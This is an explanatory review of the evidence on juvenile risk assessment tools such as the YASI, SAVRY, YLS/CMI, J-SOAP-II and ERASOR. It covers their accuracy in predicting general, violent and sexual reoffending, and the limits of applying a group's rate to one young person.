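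In the North Dakota study, for example, the YASI had a moderate AUC of 0.66 over three years, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.75. The expected reoffending rates were 10 to 20% for low-risk young people, 30 to 40% for moderate and 50 to 60% for high, but Matz and Martinez observed 38%, 67% and 67%. An officer who relied on the expected rates would have underestimated the low-risk group's reoffending by at least 18 percentage points. Part of the gap may be because the study counted truancy and under-age drinking as reoffending. The high-risk figure is also of little use by itself, because it represents six young people out of nine, and the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 93%. When Matz and Martinez looked at only the first year after supervision, the tool's accuracy was close to negligible.

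This is why an agency that adopts a tool from elsewhere needs to test it on its own population. In *Top Common Mistakes or Misunderstandings in Juvenile Risk Assessment*, a National District Attorneys Association article, Larsen and Broderick report asking a state's YASI trainer when the state would run that test. The trainer replied that there was no need because the tool was "self-validating", but no tool is self-validating. Larsen and Broderick also want agencies to repeat the test as the population changes, and consider a validation study from a decade ago out of date.

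Differences between places and samples also appear when researchers pool many studies in a meta-analysis. Some variation between results is inevitable, because each study has a limited number of people in it. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond what chance would produce. To measure it, researchers first calculate Q:

Q = Σ w × (study's result − pooled result)²

The weight w is larger for more precise studies. If only chance were at work, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one. The index I² is the share of Q above that level:

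I² = (Q − (number of studies − 1)) ÷ Q

With 11 studies and a Q of 40, I² is (40 − 10) ÷ 40, or 75%. Viljoen and colleagues treat 25% as low, 50% as medium and 75% as high, and many of their own pooled results were in the medium to high range. When a pooled AUC of 0.67 has high heterogeneity, it averages results that differ by more than chance would explain. A court therefore cannot assume that the tool performs at the average in its own county, and a good result in one county may not hold in another.

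### Applying a group's rate to one person

Larsen and Broderick cite a study of the YASI that counted new petitions, meaning referrals to court on new charges, over one year. The rate was 9.9% in the low-risk group, 24.9% in the medium-risk group and 36.8% in the high-risk group. High-risk young people had new petitions almost four times as often as low-risk ones, so the tool clearly distinguished between the groups. But 63.2% of the high-risk group had no new petition, so a judge who expected every young person in that group to be back in court within the year would have been wrong nearly two times out of three.

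People disagree about what the 36.8% means for any one member of the group. Larsen and Broderick apply group rates directly to the individual, and write that a low-risk juvenile has a "roughly 10% chance" of committing a crime. Many people would make the same inference from group to individual without noticing it.

Those who object to applying a group's rate to one young person point out that the study measured how often the group reoffended, not anyone's individual chance. A rate of 37 in 100 could come from 100 young people who each have a 37% chance, or from 37 who are almost certain to reoffend and 63 who almost certainly will not. The study's results would look the same either way. A larger study would narrow the margin of error around the group's rate, but it would not settle which is true, and the individual would still either reoffend or not.

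Their other objection is that everyone belongs to many groups. A 15-year-old girl with a high score belongs to the study's high-risk group, but she is also a girl, perhaps a first offender, and perhaps someone who has just moved away from the friends she got into trouble with. Each of those groups has its own reoffending rate, and the score doesn't show which one to use. Larsen and Broderick face this problem themselves with a low-risk juvenile charged with murder. They would not release him because of his score alone, partly because any new offence could be "anything from murder to stealing a pack of chewing gum". The 9.9% rate may also not apply to him, since presumably very few of the young people it was based on had been charged with murder.

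Defenders of the practice reply that these objections would rule out much of medicine and all of insurance. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 10% risk of complications is also reporting what happened to other people. On this view, an individual's probability is just the rate in the most relevant group with available data, and it changes when someone learns more about the person. A judge who ignores the score and relies on experience is still comparing the young person with earlier ones, but has not counted them and may mainly remember the cases that went wrong.

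The defenders are right that a group's rate is evidence about its members, and it would be odd to treat a young person from the 36.8% group exactly like one from the 9.9% group. But the rate does not measure an individual's risk. The study supports saying that about 37 of every 100 young people in the first group had a new petition within a year. Saying that one of them has a 37% chance also assumes that nothing else known about him makes a difference, and the court usually knows a good deal more about him at a disposition hearing.

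How much the distinction matters depends on the decision. An agency with 100 treatment places and 300 young people can reasonably offer them first to those with the highest scores. Some places will go to people who would not have reoffended, but the agency will still do better than by drawing names at random, and each mistake does only modest harm. When the decision is confinement, all the harm from a mistake falls on one person. Viljoen and colleagues similarly support using the tools to assess sexual reoffending, but consider that the tools may be inadequate for decisions that require great precision, such as preventive detention or putting an adolescent on a sex offender register for life.

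### Why scores expire

A validation study links a score at one time to offences over a set period afterwards. It does not support predictions outside that period. Rich notes that the most widely used juvenile tools for sexual reoffending, unlike the tools for adults, in effect have expiration dates, and calls for assessments that estimate short-term risk.

The six-month limit on J-SOAP-II scores and the age limit on JSORRAT-II scores exist for different reasons. Prentky and Righthand want clinicians to reassess adolescents frequently, or at least rescore the two dynamic scales, because adolescents are "moving targets" whose thinking and circumstances can change quickly. A boy who had just changed homes and was refusing treatment in January may be settled and cooperative by July.

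Epperson and colleagues explain that the JSORRAT-II's estimates stop at 18 because nobody had validated it for offences after that age. The forecast therefore covers nearly six years for a boy assessed just after his twelfth birthday, but only two months for one assessed at 17 years and ten months. The score is almost no help to a judge deciding whether the older boy should be on a register at 30.

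Scores also become outdated as time passes without a new offence. Suppose that 11 of every 100 boys with a certain score commit another sexual offence within five years, and that eight of the 11 do so in the first two years. A boy who reaches the end of the second year without a new offence belongs to a group of 92, of whom three will reoffend in the remaining three years. His score is the same, but the relevant rate has fallen from 11% to about 3%.

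The numbers in that example are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Carpentier and colleagues followed 351 adolescents for an average of 22 years after an assessment for sexual offending, and found that sexual reoffending occurred mainly in the early years and then levelled off. They add that the usual tools rely on past or current circumstances and are not designed to capture how a young person later develops. Matz and Martinez counted offences of all kinds in North Dakota and found that the risk was greatest in the first 50 to 100 days after supervision ended.

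Some evidence suggests that old scores can still be useful. In *Long-Term Predictive Validity of the Juvenile Sex Offender Assessment Protocol–II*, researchers followed 166 juveniles into adulthood for an average of 10.75 years. The J-SOAP-II total, the sexual drive scale and the combined static score all predicted sexual reoffending as an adult. Scores can still need expiry dates, because the study used AUCs, which test how well scores rank people by risk. Risk can fall for everyone in a group while the order stays much the same. A score from ten years ago may therefore still show which of two men was more likely to reoffend, while greatly overstating the risk that either poses now.

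## How well the tools predict general and violent reoffending

Most validation studies find that the tools rank young people by their risk of general and violent reoffending better than chance, but average accuracy is modest and results vary widely. A tool that works well in one court can be nearly useless in another, and researchers cannot yet predict which result an agency will get. Some of the favourable findings come from people who built the tool they were testing.

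### What the reviews found

The usual benchmark is a 2007 meta-analysis of 28 studies of juvenile justice instruments. *Assessing the predictive validity of the Network Inventory* (Baglivio, Wolff and Jackowski, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis found an average AUC of 0.64. That is at the bottom of the range researchers conventionally call moderate.

The choice between the leading tools seems to matter little. Olver, Stockdale and Wormith (2009), in *Risk Assessment with Young Offenders*, collected 49 published and unpublished studies of 8,746 young people and used 44 in their main analyses. They compared the SAVRY, the youth versions of an adult inventory (including the YLS/CMI) and the youth version of the Psychopathy Checklist, which measures traits such as callousness. All three predicted general, non-violent and violent reoffending, and none was clearly better for any of these outcomes.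 However, the studies followed young people for a shorter time than similar research on adults, which averaged about five years, so they are better evidence about the near future than about whether a 15-year-old will still be offending at 20.

SBU, the Swedish agency that evaluates methods in health care and social services, set stricter conditions for its review, *Risk and needs assessment regarding reoffending in adolescents* (2019). Reviewers accepted only studies with a low or moderate risk of bias and at least six months of follow-up, and they excluded locally developed tools and sexual offences. The remaining 43 articles came from 11 countries and covered 21,698 young people, 82% of them boys.

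On a four-step scale from very low to high, the reviewers had moderate certainty that the tools reach an AUC of at least 0.65, the minimum they considered useful in practice. For the SAVRY alone, certainty was moderate for violent reoffending but low for other crime. The reviewers had low certainty that the tools can identify young people at low risk, and very low certainty that they can identify those at medium to high risk. These ratings mainly reflect how few and small the studies were, which left wide margins of error. The risk labels may work better than the ratings suggest, but in 2019 there was too little research to show it. SBU now warns on its website that the state of knowledge may have changed since then.

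Research on the SAVRY shows how far results can differ for a single tool. Barboni, von Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive validity of the structured assessment of violence risk in youth (SAVRY)*, screened 1,845 references and found 13 reports that met their criteria. The AUCs ranged from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.87. They saw no pattern linking these results to the young people's characteristics, how assessors used the tool or how each study measured reoffending, but a real pattern would be hard to detect with only 13 reports. Chance accounts for some of the spread, since the 95% interval is 0.28 to 0.61 for the lowest result and 0.62 to 1 for the highest.

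### The same tool in different places

The YLS/CMI's accuracy also varies, even though the tool has the same 42 items almost everywhere. The table shows seven of the studies listed in SBU's *Characteristics of included studies* (2019), an appendix to the Swedish review. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Setting | Who scored the tool | Young people | AUC, any reoffending | AUC, violent reoffending |
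|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile court, Spain | Court staff | 210 | 0.83 (0.77–0.89) | Not reported |
| Community and custody, Canada | Researchers | 167 | 0.71 (0.63–0.80) | 0.75 (0.68–0.82) |
| Justice centre, Australia | Researchers | 213 | 0.71 (0.62–0.81) | 0.66 (0.57–0.74) |
| Community supervision, Australia | Clinicians in their everyday work | 4,401 | 0.69 (0.67–0.70) | 0.67 (0.65–0.70) |
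| Juvenile court, United States | Court officers | 359 | 0.65 (0.59–0.72) | 0.57 (0.46–0.68) |
| Probation, Singapore | Research team | 3,264 | 0.64 (0.62–0.66) | 0.62 (0.59–0.65), boys only |
| Juvenile and family court, United States | Court officers | 1,720 | 0.60 (0.58–0.63) | Not reported |

Chance cannot explain all of these differences, because the large Australian study and the larger American one have narrow intervals that do not overlap. The clinicians in the Australian study were doing their ordinary jobs, so routine use does not always produce weak results. But both American courts also relied on their own officers, and their results were among the weakest.

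Training may be part of the reason. The Spanish court staff trained two days a week for two months, while officers in the smaller American study attended a two-day workshop and then did three practice cases. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training. For example, the Australian researchers counted convictions, while the American ones counted new petitions to the court.

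Evidence on violent reoffending is more limited than evidence on reoffending in general because violent reoffending is less common. In the smaller American study, only 21 of the 359 young people committed a new violent offence during an average follow-up of 18 months. The tool's AUC of 0.57 for violence was not significantly better than chance, but the confidence interval was so wide that the tool could have been anywhere from useless to moderately accurate.

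Two of the studies also give reoffending rates by risk level. In Singapore, 15% of the low-risk group reoffended over an average of nearly five years, compared with 39% of the medium-risk group and 53% of the high-risk group. In the larger American study, the two-year rates were about 28%, 50% and 56% for boys and girls combined. Officers there could learn something useful from a low rating, but very little from whether a youth was rated medium or high.

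One of the stronger results for the SAVRY comes from the juvenile court in Almería, Spain. Ortega-Campos, García-García and Zaldívar-Basurto (2017), in *The Predictive Validity of the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth*, studied 594 young people aged 14 to 17 when they offended. Within two years, 35.5% faced a new court case. The total of the risk items had an AUC of 0.737, and the "summary risk rating" 0.748. Reoffenders averaged 10.6 points on the risk total and the others 4.6, although the two groups' scores overlapped considerably. One of the clearest differences was in delinquent friends, an item assessors rated moderate or high for about 64% of reoffenders and 30% of the others.

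The study is stronger evidence that the SAVRY's items predict general reoffending than that an assessor's judgement of "high risk" predicts violence. The outcome was any new court case, although the developers designed the tool to assess violence. The summary rating was a number from 0 to 36, whereas assessors normally judge the risk to be low, moderate or high.

It may have helped that Ortega-Campos and colleagues included everyone charged during the study year, while most researchers study young people who have already received a sanction. A group that ranges from one-off shoplifters to persistent offenders is easier to rank by risk than one from which a court has already removed the minor cases. The same tool could therefore appear more accurate among young people first arriving at court than among those in a secure facility, even if assessors scored it equally well in both settings.

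Comparing two tools is fairer when both are used on the same young people. *The Predictive Validity of Savry Ratings for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore* compares the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI this way. Ortega-Campos and colleagues cite it as evidence that the SAVRY predicts about as well as other instruments, which agrees with the earlier meta-analysis by Olver and colleagues.

### How far risk levels separate in the field

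Courts and probation offices usually act on a risk level, so they need to know how much reoffending differs from one level to the next. *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Instruments in Juvenile Justice* (Baird, Healy and colleagues, 2013) measured this difference in ten American jurisdictions where ordinary staff had done the scoring. The researchers worked for the National Council on Crime and Delinquency (NCCD), a non-profit research organisation, and the US Justice Department funded the study. They followed young people for 12 months in all but one jurisdiction and usually counted a new adjudication (a juvenile court's finding of guilt) as reoffending.

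| Tool and place | Low | Medium | High | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCP, Oregon | 5% | 14% | 23% | 0.70 |
| JSC, boys in Solano County, California | 19% | 48% | 64% | 0.68 |
| YASI, Virginia | 11% | 27% | 42% | 0.68 |
| CRN, probation in Georgia | 25% | 52% | 58% | 0.64 (includes young people in state custody) |
| Arizona courts' own tool | 13% | 22% | 29% | 0.62 |
| PACT, probation in Florida | 30% | 44% | 52% | 0.59 (criminal history), 0.63 (social history) |
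| YLS/CMI, probation in Nebraska | 18% | 23% | 25% | 0.55 |
| YLS/CMI, Arkansas | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0.40 |

In Oregon, Solano County and Virginia, reoffending rose steeply from each risk level to the next. In Georgia and Florida, the low-risk group's reoffending rate was clearly different from the others, but the medium- and high-risk groups' rates were only six to eight percentage points apart. Georgia's tool also rated 77% of young people low risk and 4% high risk, so it did little to distinguish most of them from one another.

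Nebraska's probation office assessed 1,077 young people, and those rated high risk reoffended only seven percentage points more often than those rated low risk. An officer who reserved close supervision for the high-risk group would have done little better than choosing young people at random. The Arkansas figures look even worse, but they cover only 119 young people, of whom about 13 reoffended and only six were rated low risk. Baird and colleagues themselves gave this result little weight.

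The same risk label also corresponded to very different reoffending rates in different states. Oregon's high-risk group reoffended less often than Florida's low-risk group. Solano County's rates were high partly because the county had already kept most low-risk young people off probation.

Poor scoring may explain some of the weak results. Baird and colleagues had staff rate ten young people from their files and videotaped interviews. Nebraska's probation officers agreed with one another 79% of the time but with an expert only 39% of the time. But Oregon's tool had the highest AUC in the study even though its staff matched the expert just 62% of the time.

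Five members of the study's advisory board, including the psychologist Jennifer Skeem, published a dissent in the same volume. They argued that the study could not separate the quality of a tool from how well it was used, and pointed to more favourable research on the YLS/CMI elsewhere. In Virginia, the YASI's high-risk group had a reoffending rate 15 percentage points above that of its medium-risk group, while an earlier New York study of the same tool found a gap of only 3.8 points in arrests over a year. The dissenters objected that Baird and colleagues had picked the least favourable of 20 mostly positive comparisons from New York. Even so, nobody would have expected so small a gap from the Virginia figures alone.

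The two sides also disagreed about how to repair a tool with poorly separated risk levels. The dissenters thought many agencies could keep their tool and move its cut-offs to suit the local population, since a case that is high-risk for one agency may be average for another. In Georgia, for instance, the scores ranked young people moderately well even though the medium and high levels were nearly the same.

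Baird and colleagues preferred to build new tools from the few items most closely linked to reoffending. Florida's PACT had put 66% of boys on probation in the low-risk group, and 31% of that group reoffended. The new tool put 22% in the low-risk group, and 20% of those boys reoffended. Some of that improvement comes from making the group more selective, which changing PACT's cut-off could also do. Baird and colleagues answered that changing the cut-offs had significantly improved results in only one place, Georgia.

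### Why longer tools do not predict much better

Some tools take a few minutes and others take hours, so agencies want to know whether the extra questions improve prediction. The 2007 meta-analysis tentatively reported that brief instruments were less accurate. The NCCD study did not find this disadvantage. The dissenters counted nine items in Solano County's tool and 32 in Virginia's, and both tools had an AUC of 0.68.

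Baird and colleagues went further and argued that simple tools generally do better, because weak items dilute the strong ones. Their own results give this limited support. They tested only three of their new tools on young people whose data they had not used to build them, and the dissenters calculated an average AUC gain of 0.02 in those tests. They tested the other new tools on the same samples they had used to build them, which usually makes a tool look more accurate.

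An experiment with adult instruments offers one explanation for these similar results. Researchers mixed the items of four established tools in a coffee can and drew from them at random to make four new tools, which predicted violent and non-violent offences as well as the originals did. According to Skeem and her fellow dissenters, the original tools measured the same few things in different words: criminal history, an irresponsible lifestyle, antisocial attitudes and traits, and problems with drugs or alcohol. Once a tool has a reasonable sample of these, further questions add little to the forecast.

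Extra questions may still help staff choose treatment. The dissenters accepted that longer tools would need evidence of this benefit, because asking about a boy's family and friends takes staff time even if no one uses the answers.

### When developers test their own tools

NCCD had an interest in the outcome of its comparison because it had developed the JSC, one of the three tools it rated most highly. The dissenters raised this as a possible conflict of interest. Baird and colleagues replied that the JSC was in the public domain and that they did not actively promote it, although NCCD used it as a default component of its own assessment system. They also pointed out that one dissenter, Edward Latessa, promoted a tool he had developed in Ohio. The advisory board included developers of commercial tools in the study.

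The JSC's figures are good, but the YASI, a rival commercial product, had the same AUC, and Oregon's tool had a slightly higher one. NCCD's interest in the JSC is more of a concern for its conclusion that the JSC was more likely than the other general-purpose tools to work in new places. That conclusion relied partly on approximate versions of the JSC that NCCD built from other agencies' data.

A recent study from Florida raises the same concern. Baglivio and colleagues tested the NIRVANA, an 86-item assessment for young people in programmes meant to keep them out of the justice system. Michael Baglivio is the chief executive of Analytic Initiatives, which developed the tool, and Katherine Jackowski is its president. The article states their positions and the company's role, but its disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest.

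The study followed 17,894 young people for a year after their first assessment, and 11.5% of them were arrested for a new offence. An index of risk and protective factors predicted these arrests with an AUC of 0.747. Among the 5% with the highest scores, 40% were arrested, compared with 1.6% of the 5% with the lowest. The highest-scoring group was arrested at more than three times the overall rate, but most of its members were not arrested, and it contained only about a sixth of all those who were.

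These results do not apply directly to a juvenile court, because most of the young people had no formal record and nearly a third were under 12. The AUC was 0.793 for the under-12s and 0.716 for those aged 12 or over, so the older group's figure is the better comparison with the court tools.

The result for violent offences is less certain. Baglivio and colleagues put each arrested young person in one category according to the most serious charge, so the categories should add up to 2,064, the number arrested. Instead, the published table lists 1,993 violent offences, 521 non-violent felonies and 1,165 misdemeanours, which total 3,679. At least one count must be wrong, so the reported AUC of 0.734 for violence needs checking before anyone relies on it.

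Developers can influence results without being dishonest, because they choose the outcome, the follow-up period and the cut-offs, and may train staff more thoroughly than an agency would on its own. They also have a reason to publish good results and put poor ones aside. Still, a developer's involvement does not prove that a figure is inflated. The New York study of the YASI came from the company that sells the tool, yet it reported only a small gap between medium and high risk. In Florida, other researchers had already found AUCs of 0.737 to 0.742 for the assessment that the NIRVANA replaced, so the developers' figure is close to what an outsider might have expected.

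The practical safeguard is for someone else to test the tool again. In their 2009 review, Vincent and colleagues call for two tests of agreement between raters, carried out in juvenile justice settings by people other than the tool's developer. Baglivio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured this agreement for the NIRVANA. The company also keeps the scoring rules private, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out why a young person received a particular score.

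### Comparison with other prognostic tools

Defenders of the tools reply that AUCs in the 0.60s and low 0.70s are normal for predictions of human outcomes, and that doctors accept some prognostic tools with similar accuracy. Tools for adults do no better. Skeem and her colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 studies in which nine instruments for predicting violence in adults had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71. They suspect that accuracy has a ceiling, which a tool can reach with a few good items. A ceiling is plausible because reoffending depends a lot on events after the assessment, such as whether a boy changes schools or an older friend gets out of custody.

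The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who rejects the tools merely because they make many mistakes, but it does not show that they are accurate enough for every purpose. A patient can refuse a further test that a doctor suggests on the basis of a modestly accurate score, but a young person cannot refuse a custodial disposition. The dissenters also cite a minimum AUC of 0.70 for clinical use, which only Oregon's tool reached in the NCCD study.

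## How well the tools predict sexual reoffending

On average, the tools for sexual reoffending rank boys by risk with AUCs in the mid-0.60s, about as accurately as the general tools rank young people for any reoffending. But few adolescents commit another sexual offence, and studies of the same tool often disagree. Almost all of the research is about boys.

### How often adolescents commit another sexual offence

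Caldwell (2016), in *Quantifying the Decline in Juvenile Sexual Recidivism Rates*, pooled 106 studies of 33,783 adolescents whom courts had found responsible for a sexual offence. Over an average of about five years, 4.92% committed another. The rate was 10.30% in studies from 1980 to 1995 and 2.75% in those from 2000 to 2015, a fall of 73%. A study's starting date still predicted its rate after Caldwell controlled for the length of follow-up.

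A newer synthesis also found that sexual reoffending is uncommon, but not that it has declined. *A meta-analysis of trends in general, sexual, and violent recidivism among youth* (Lussier, McCuish and colleagues, 2024) combined 158 studies of 30,396 adolescents and found that, on average, 8% reoffended sexually, 18% violently and 44% in any way. According to Carpentier and colleagues, the sexual rate in that synthesis was 8 to 9% in samples from before 2000 and 5% in samples from 2000 to 2009. The difference was not statistically significant, and they think it probably reflects changes in how researchers defined reoffending, how long they followed people and whom they studied.

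Longer follow-ups find more sexual reoffending, but it remains a small part of total reoffending. In the 22-year Canadian study by Carpentier and colleagues, 13.4% of the 351 boys were charged with another sexual offence, while 62.4% reoffended in some way, most often with property offences. They also cite a British study of 920 adolescents in which the sexual reoffending rate was 7% after five years and 13% after 35. In another Canadian study, 7.7% of adolescents who had offended sexually had a later sexual offence on record by age 23, compared with 6.1% of those who had committed only non-sexual offences, so a first sexual offence only weakly predicted a later one.

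Rates also vary from place to place. Viljoen and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis includes a Swiss sample in which 3.1% reoffended sexually and a Canadian clinic sample in which 35% did, although both follow-ups lasted about four years. In studies of the JSORRAT-II, 12.4% of a Utah sample and 7.2% of an Iowa sample reoffended sexually during the period covered by juvenile records. A probability based on the Utah sample would have been much too high for the Iowa boys. According to Rich's *Assessment of Risk for Sexual Reoffense in Juveniles Who Commit Sexual Offenses*, a review for the US Justice Department, the tool's developers let assessors outside Utah, Iowa and two other states use the score only to compare a boy with others, not to state his probability of reoffending.

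### What official records miss

Most of these figures come from official records, so they probably understate how many adolescents reoffend, as Carpentier and Proulx (2021) note in *Recidivism Rates of Treated, Non-Treated and Dropout Adolescent Who Have Sexually Offended*. Studies also differ in which records they use and how they define reoffending. *Effectiveness of Residential Treatment for Juveniles with Problematic Sexual Behavior* (2022) reviewed six treatment studies, each with a slightly different definition. One counted only arrests and convictions in the adult system, so it would have counted a boy who left treatment at 15 and offended again at 16 as a success.

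Unrecorded offences distort the reoffending rate more than they distort the AUC. Suppose that 10 of every 100 boys have a recorded new sexual offence and another 10 commit one that is never recorded. The true rate is 20%, twice the recorded rate. But if the two groups of reoffenders have similar scores, a tool with a true AUC of 0.70 would still have a measured AUC of about 0.68. Closer supervision of high-scoring boys would make their offences more likely to be recorded, which would make the tool look better than it is.

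### What the main meta-analysis found

Viljoen and colleagues screened 1,164 abstracts and asked tool developers and other experts for unpublished results. They included 33 studies, most of them unpublished or still in press at the time, covering 6,196 male adolescents. Over a median follow-up of about six years, an average of 10.9% reoffended sexually and 49.4% reoffended in any way. Three of the four tools were made for adolescents, while the fourth, the Static-99, is a ten-item actuarial tool for adults.

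| Tool and score | Studies | Correlation with sexual reoffending | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-SOAP-II, total | 9 | 0.19 | 0.67 (0.59–0.75) |
| ERASOR, items added up | 10 | 0.20 | 0.66 (0.61–0.72) |
| ERASOR, judged level | 9 | 0.21 | 0.66 (0.60–0.71) |
| JSORRAT-II, total | 7 | 0.12 | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) |
| Static-99, total | 8 | 0.18 | 0.67 (0.59–0.74) |
| Static-99, risk category | 4 | 0.22 | 0.70 (0.56–0.85) |

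The AUCs for total scores range from 0.64 to 0.67. One passage in the article gives 0.70 as the upper end, but the tables report that figure for the Static-99's risk categories and one scale of the J-SOAP-II. No tool predicted significantly better than another. With the ERASOR, assessors' judgement of the risk level predicted reoffending as well as the sum of the item scores did, so these studies don't show that either formulas or structured judgement predicts better.

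Total scores account for 1.4% to 4% of the variation in sexual reoffending (the square of their correlations with it). Viljoen and colleagues note that general tools correlate more strongly with general reoffending (0.25 to 0.33), and suggest that sexual reoffending may be harder to predict. But correlations shrink when few people reoffend, so much of that gap could arise because sexual reoffending is less common.

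The sexual drive scale of the J-SOAP-II predicted sexual reoffending slightly (AUC 0.61) and general reoffending not at all (0.49). Its scale for impulsive, antisocial behaviour predicted both, with AUCs of 0.63 for sexual and 0.66 for general reoffending. A boy may therefore be at risk of another sexual offence because of his sexual interests, because he breaks rules of all kinds, or both.

Single studies raised some of the averages. The JSORRAT-II's average fell from 0.64 to 0.61 without the Utah sample that its developers had used to build it, and the J-SOAP-II's fell from 0.67 to 0.65 without one unusually favourable study. Viljoen and colleagues also calculated how many missing studies with no effect would bring each correlation down to 0.10, conventionally a small effect. It would take eleven for the ERASOR but only two for the JSORRAT-II.

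Results for the same tool varied widely, and Viljoen and colleagues could not explain why. They tested nine possible reasons, including the country, the setting, the length of follow-up, the reoffending rate, whether raters agreed and whether a developer of the tool took part. None had a statistically significant effect. But the tests could have missed real effects, because there were too few studies to test each tool separately and the threshold for significance was strict. They could not test whether the definition of reoffending mattered. They also could not test whether prospective studies gave different results, because only one study was truly prospective.

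### Why studies of the same tool disagree

The J-SOAP-II is the most studied tool, and the findings on it are among the most inconsistent. The table combines AUCs from Rich with sample details from Viljoen and colleagues. The numbers of reoffenders are approximate because they were calculated from percentages.

| Boys studied | Number | Reoffended sexually | AUC, sexual | AUC, general or non-sexual |
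|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred by social services, United States | 223 | 31 | 0.83 | Not reported |
| Community treatment, United States | 60 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Community treatment, Canada | 286 | 27 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Convicted by courts, Switzerland | 223 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Residential treatment, United States | 169 | 14 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Referred for assessment, Singapore | 104 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

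With so few reoffenders, some of this spread is due to chance. In a study with eight reoffenders, each one accounts for an eighth of the AUC, so a wrong score for one boy can change it by as much as 0.125. The Swiss and Singaporean results show this instability. The antisocial scale had an AUC of 0.74 in Switzerland but 0.37 in Singapore, while the sexual drive scale had 0.51 in Switzerland and 0.72 in Singapore. The two studies had only 15 reoffenders between them, too few to support conclusions about Swiss and Singaporean adolescents.

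Chance does not explain everything, and several other reasons are plausible. The two highest AUCs in the table come from studies that looked beyond official records. One counted any sexually abusive physical contact that researchers could find, and the other used arrests, the boys' own accounts and other informants. More complete information about who reoffended may have raised these AUCs because the tool's predictions were compared with a more accurate outcome. Two people who had helped develop the J-SOAP-II were also involved in the first of these studies, and removing that study lowered the pooled AUC.

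Developers took part in the most favourable research on the other adolescent tools too. Rich identifies the original Utah study as the strongest support for the JSORRAT-II, and a study by James Worling, the ERASOR's main developer, as the strongest for that tool. The one independent study of the JSORRAT-II that Rich discusses found an AUC of 0.53. The developers' results may still be accurate, because developers may score their own tool more skilfully than other people do, but a developer will rarely do the assessment for a court.

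The tools may also predict sexual reoffending less well for boys who have committed other kinds of offence. In the Canadian study in the table, the J-SOAP-II had an AUC of 0.80 among 128 boys who had committed only sexual offences, but 0.51 among 140 who had committed other offences as well. The ERASOR's AUCs for the same groups were 0.86 and 0.54 for the total score, and 0.77 and 0.54 for the judged risk level. Jung and Thomas report a similar result for the JSORRAT-II. When researchers left out boys whose only violent offence was sexual, its AUC was 0.57 and no longer significantly better than chance. If this pattern is real, the tools do little to predict sexual reoffending by the boys with the most varied records, who are among those a court is most likely to worry about. But the Canadian comparison includes only about 27 reoffenders across both groups, so it needs repeating.

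The evidence conflicts on whether the tools predict better for younger or older adolescents. In a later study by its developers, the JSORRAT-II had an AUC of 0.73 for boys aged 11 to 13 and 0.74 for those aged 14 or 15, but 0.56 for those aged 16 or 17, perhaps because it forecasts reoffending only up to age 18. An American study of the J-SOAP-II instead found better prediction among older adolescents.

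Accuracy may also decline over longer follow-up periods. Worling and colleagues found that the ERASOR's judged level had an AUC of 0.82 over an average of 1.4 years but 0.61 over 3.7 years. For the item total, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.72. Most ERASOR items are dynamic, so a rating could become outdated as a boy's friendships, family life and attitudes change. This fits the developers' advice to use the tool only to assess short-term risk. A later study cited by Jung and Thomas found an AUC of 0.76 for the judged level and concluded that the tool works best for predicting reoffending within six months to three years.

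The long-term study by Schwartz-Mette and colleagues (2020) seems to contradict this, since J-SOAP-II scores still predicted sexual offending in adulthood. But more than half of the tool's items are static, and past behaviour cannot go out of date as a description of a boy's home life can.

### An adult tool that did as well

The adolescent tools did not predict better than the Static-99, although Viljoen and colleagues had expected them to. In two studies, researchers scored the same boys on both the ERASOR and the Static-99. The average AUC was 0.56 for the ERASOR and 0.63 for the Static-99, a difference that was not statistically significant.

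One explanation is that the adolescent and adult tools share many risk factors. For example, having assaulted a stranger is linked to sexual reoffending among both adolescents and adults. Some of the young people studied were also near the end of adolescence, with an average age of about 18 in two of the eight Static-99 studies. Viljoen and colleagues add that the designers of the adolescent tools had almost no research on how risk factors change with age, so being made for adolescents may not have given those tools much advantage.

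A good AUC does not make the Static-99's risk levels suitable for adolescents. The tool gives points for being young and for being unmarried, and nearly every adolescent is both. These points leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged, but they move every total closer to the adult cut-off for high risk. For this reason, Karl Hanson, one of the Static-99's developers, told Viljoen and colleagues that the tool might overestimate adolescents' risk and would first need separate norms for them.

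The Static-99 is also less useful for planning treatment, since none of its ten items can improve. The J-SOAP-II and the ERASOR include factors that a therapist or a family could change.

### Three tools on the same boys in Singapore

Comparisons between tools are more convincing when researchers test the tools on the same people. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* (Chu, Ng and colleagues, 2012) did this with 104 boys aged 12 to 18 whom a government psychology service had assessed. Three psychologists scored the ERASOR, the J-SOAP-II and the general-purpose YLS/CMI from the boys' files without knowing who had reoffended. Over about four and a half years, eight boys reoffended sexually and 27 committed a non-sexual offence.

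| Tool | AUC, sexual (95% interval) | AUC, non-sexual (95% interval) | Agreement between raters (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERASOR, judged level | 0.83 (0.70–0.96) | 0.69 (0.58–0.80) | 0.43 |
| ERASOR, items added up | 0.74 (0.61–0.88) | 0.66 (0.54–0.78) | 0.49 |
| J-SOAP-II, total | 0.51 (0.33–0.69) | 0.79 (0.68–0.89) | 0.77 |
| YLS/CMI, total | 0.29 (0.15–0.44) | 0.65 (0.53–0.76) | 0.67 |

The YLS/CMI did worse than chance at predicting sexual reoffending. The boys who committed another sexual offence tended to have lower scores than the others, so an agency that relied on the YLS/CMI would have given them less attention. This supports Vincent and colleagues' advice not to use a general tool for this purpose. However, the result is extreme compared with the larger meta-analysis by Olver and colleagues, in which general tools had weak positive correlations with sexual reoffending, from 0.06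 to 0.19.

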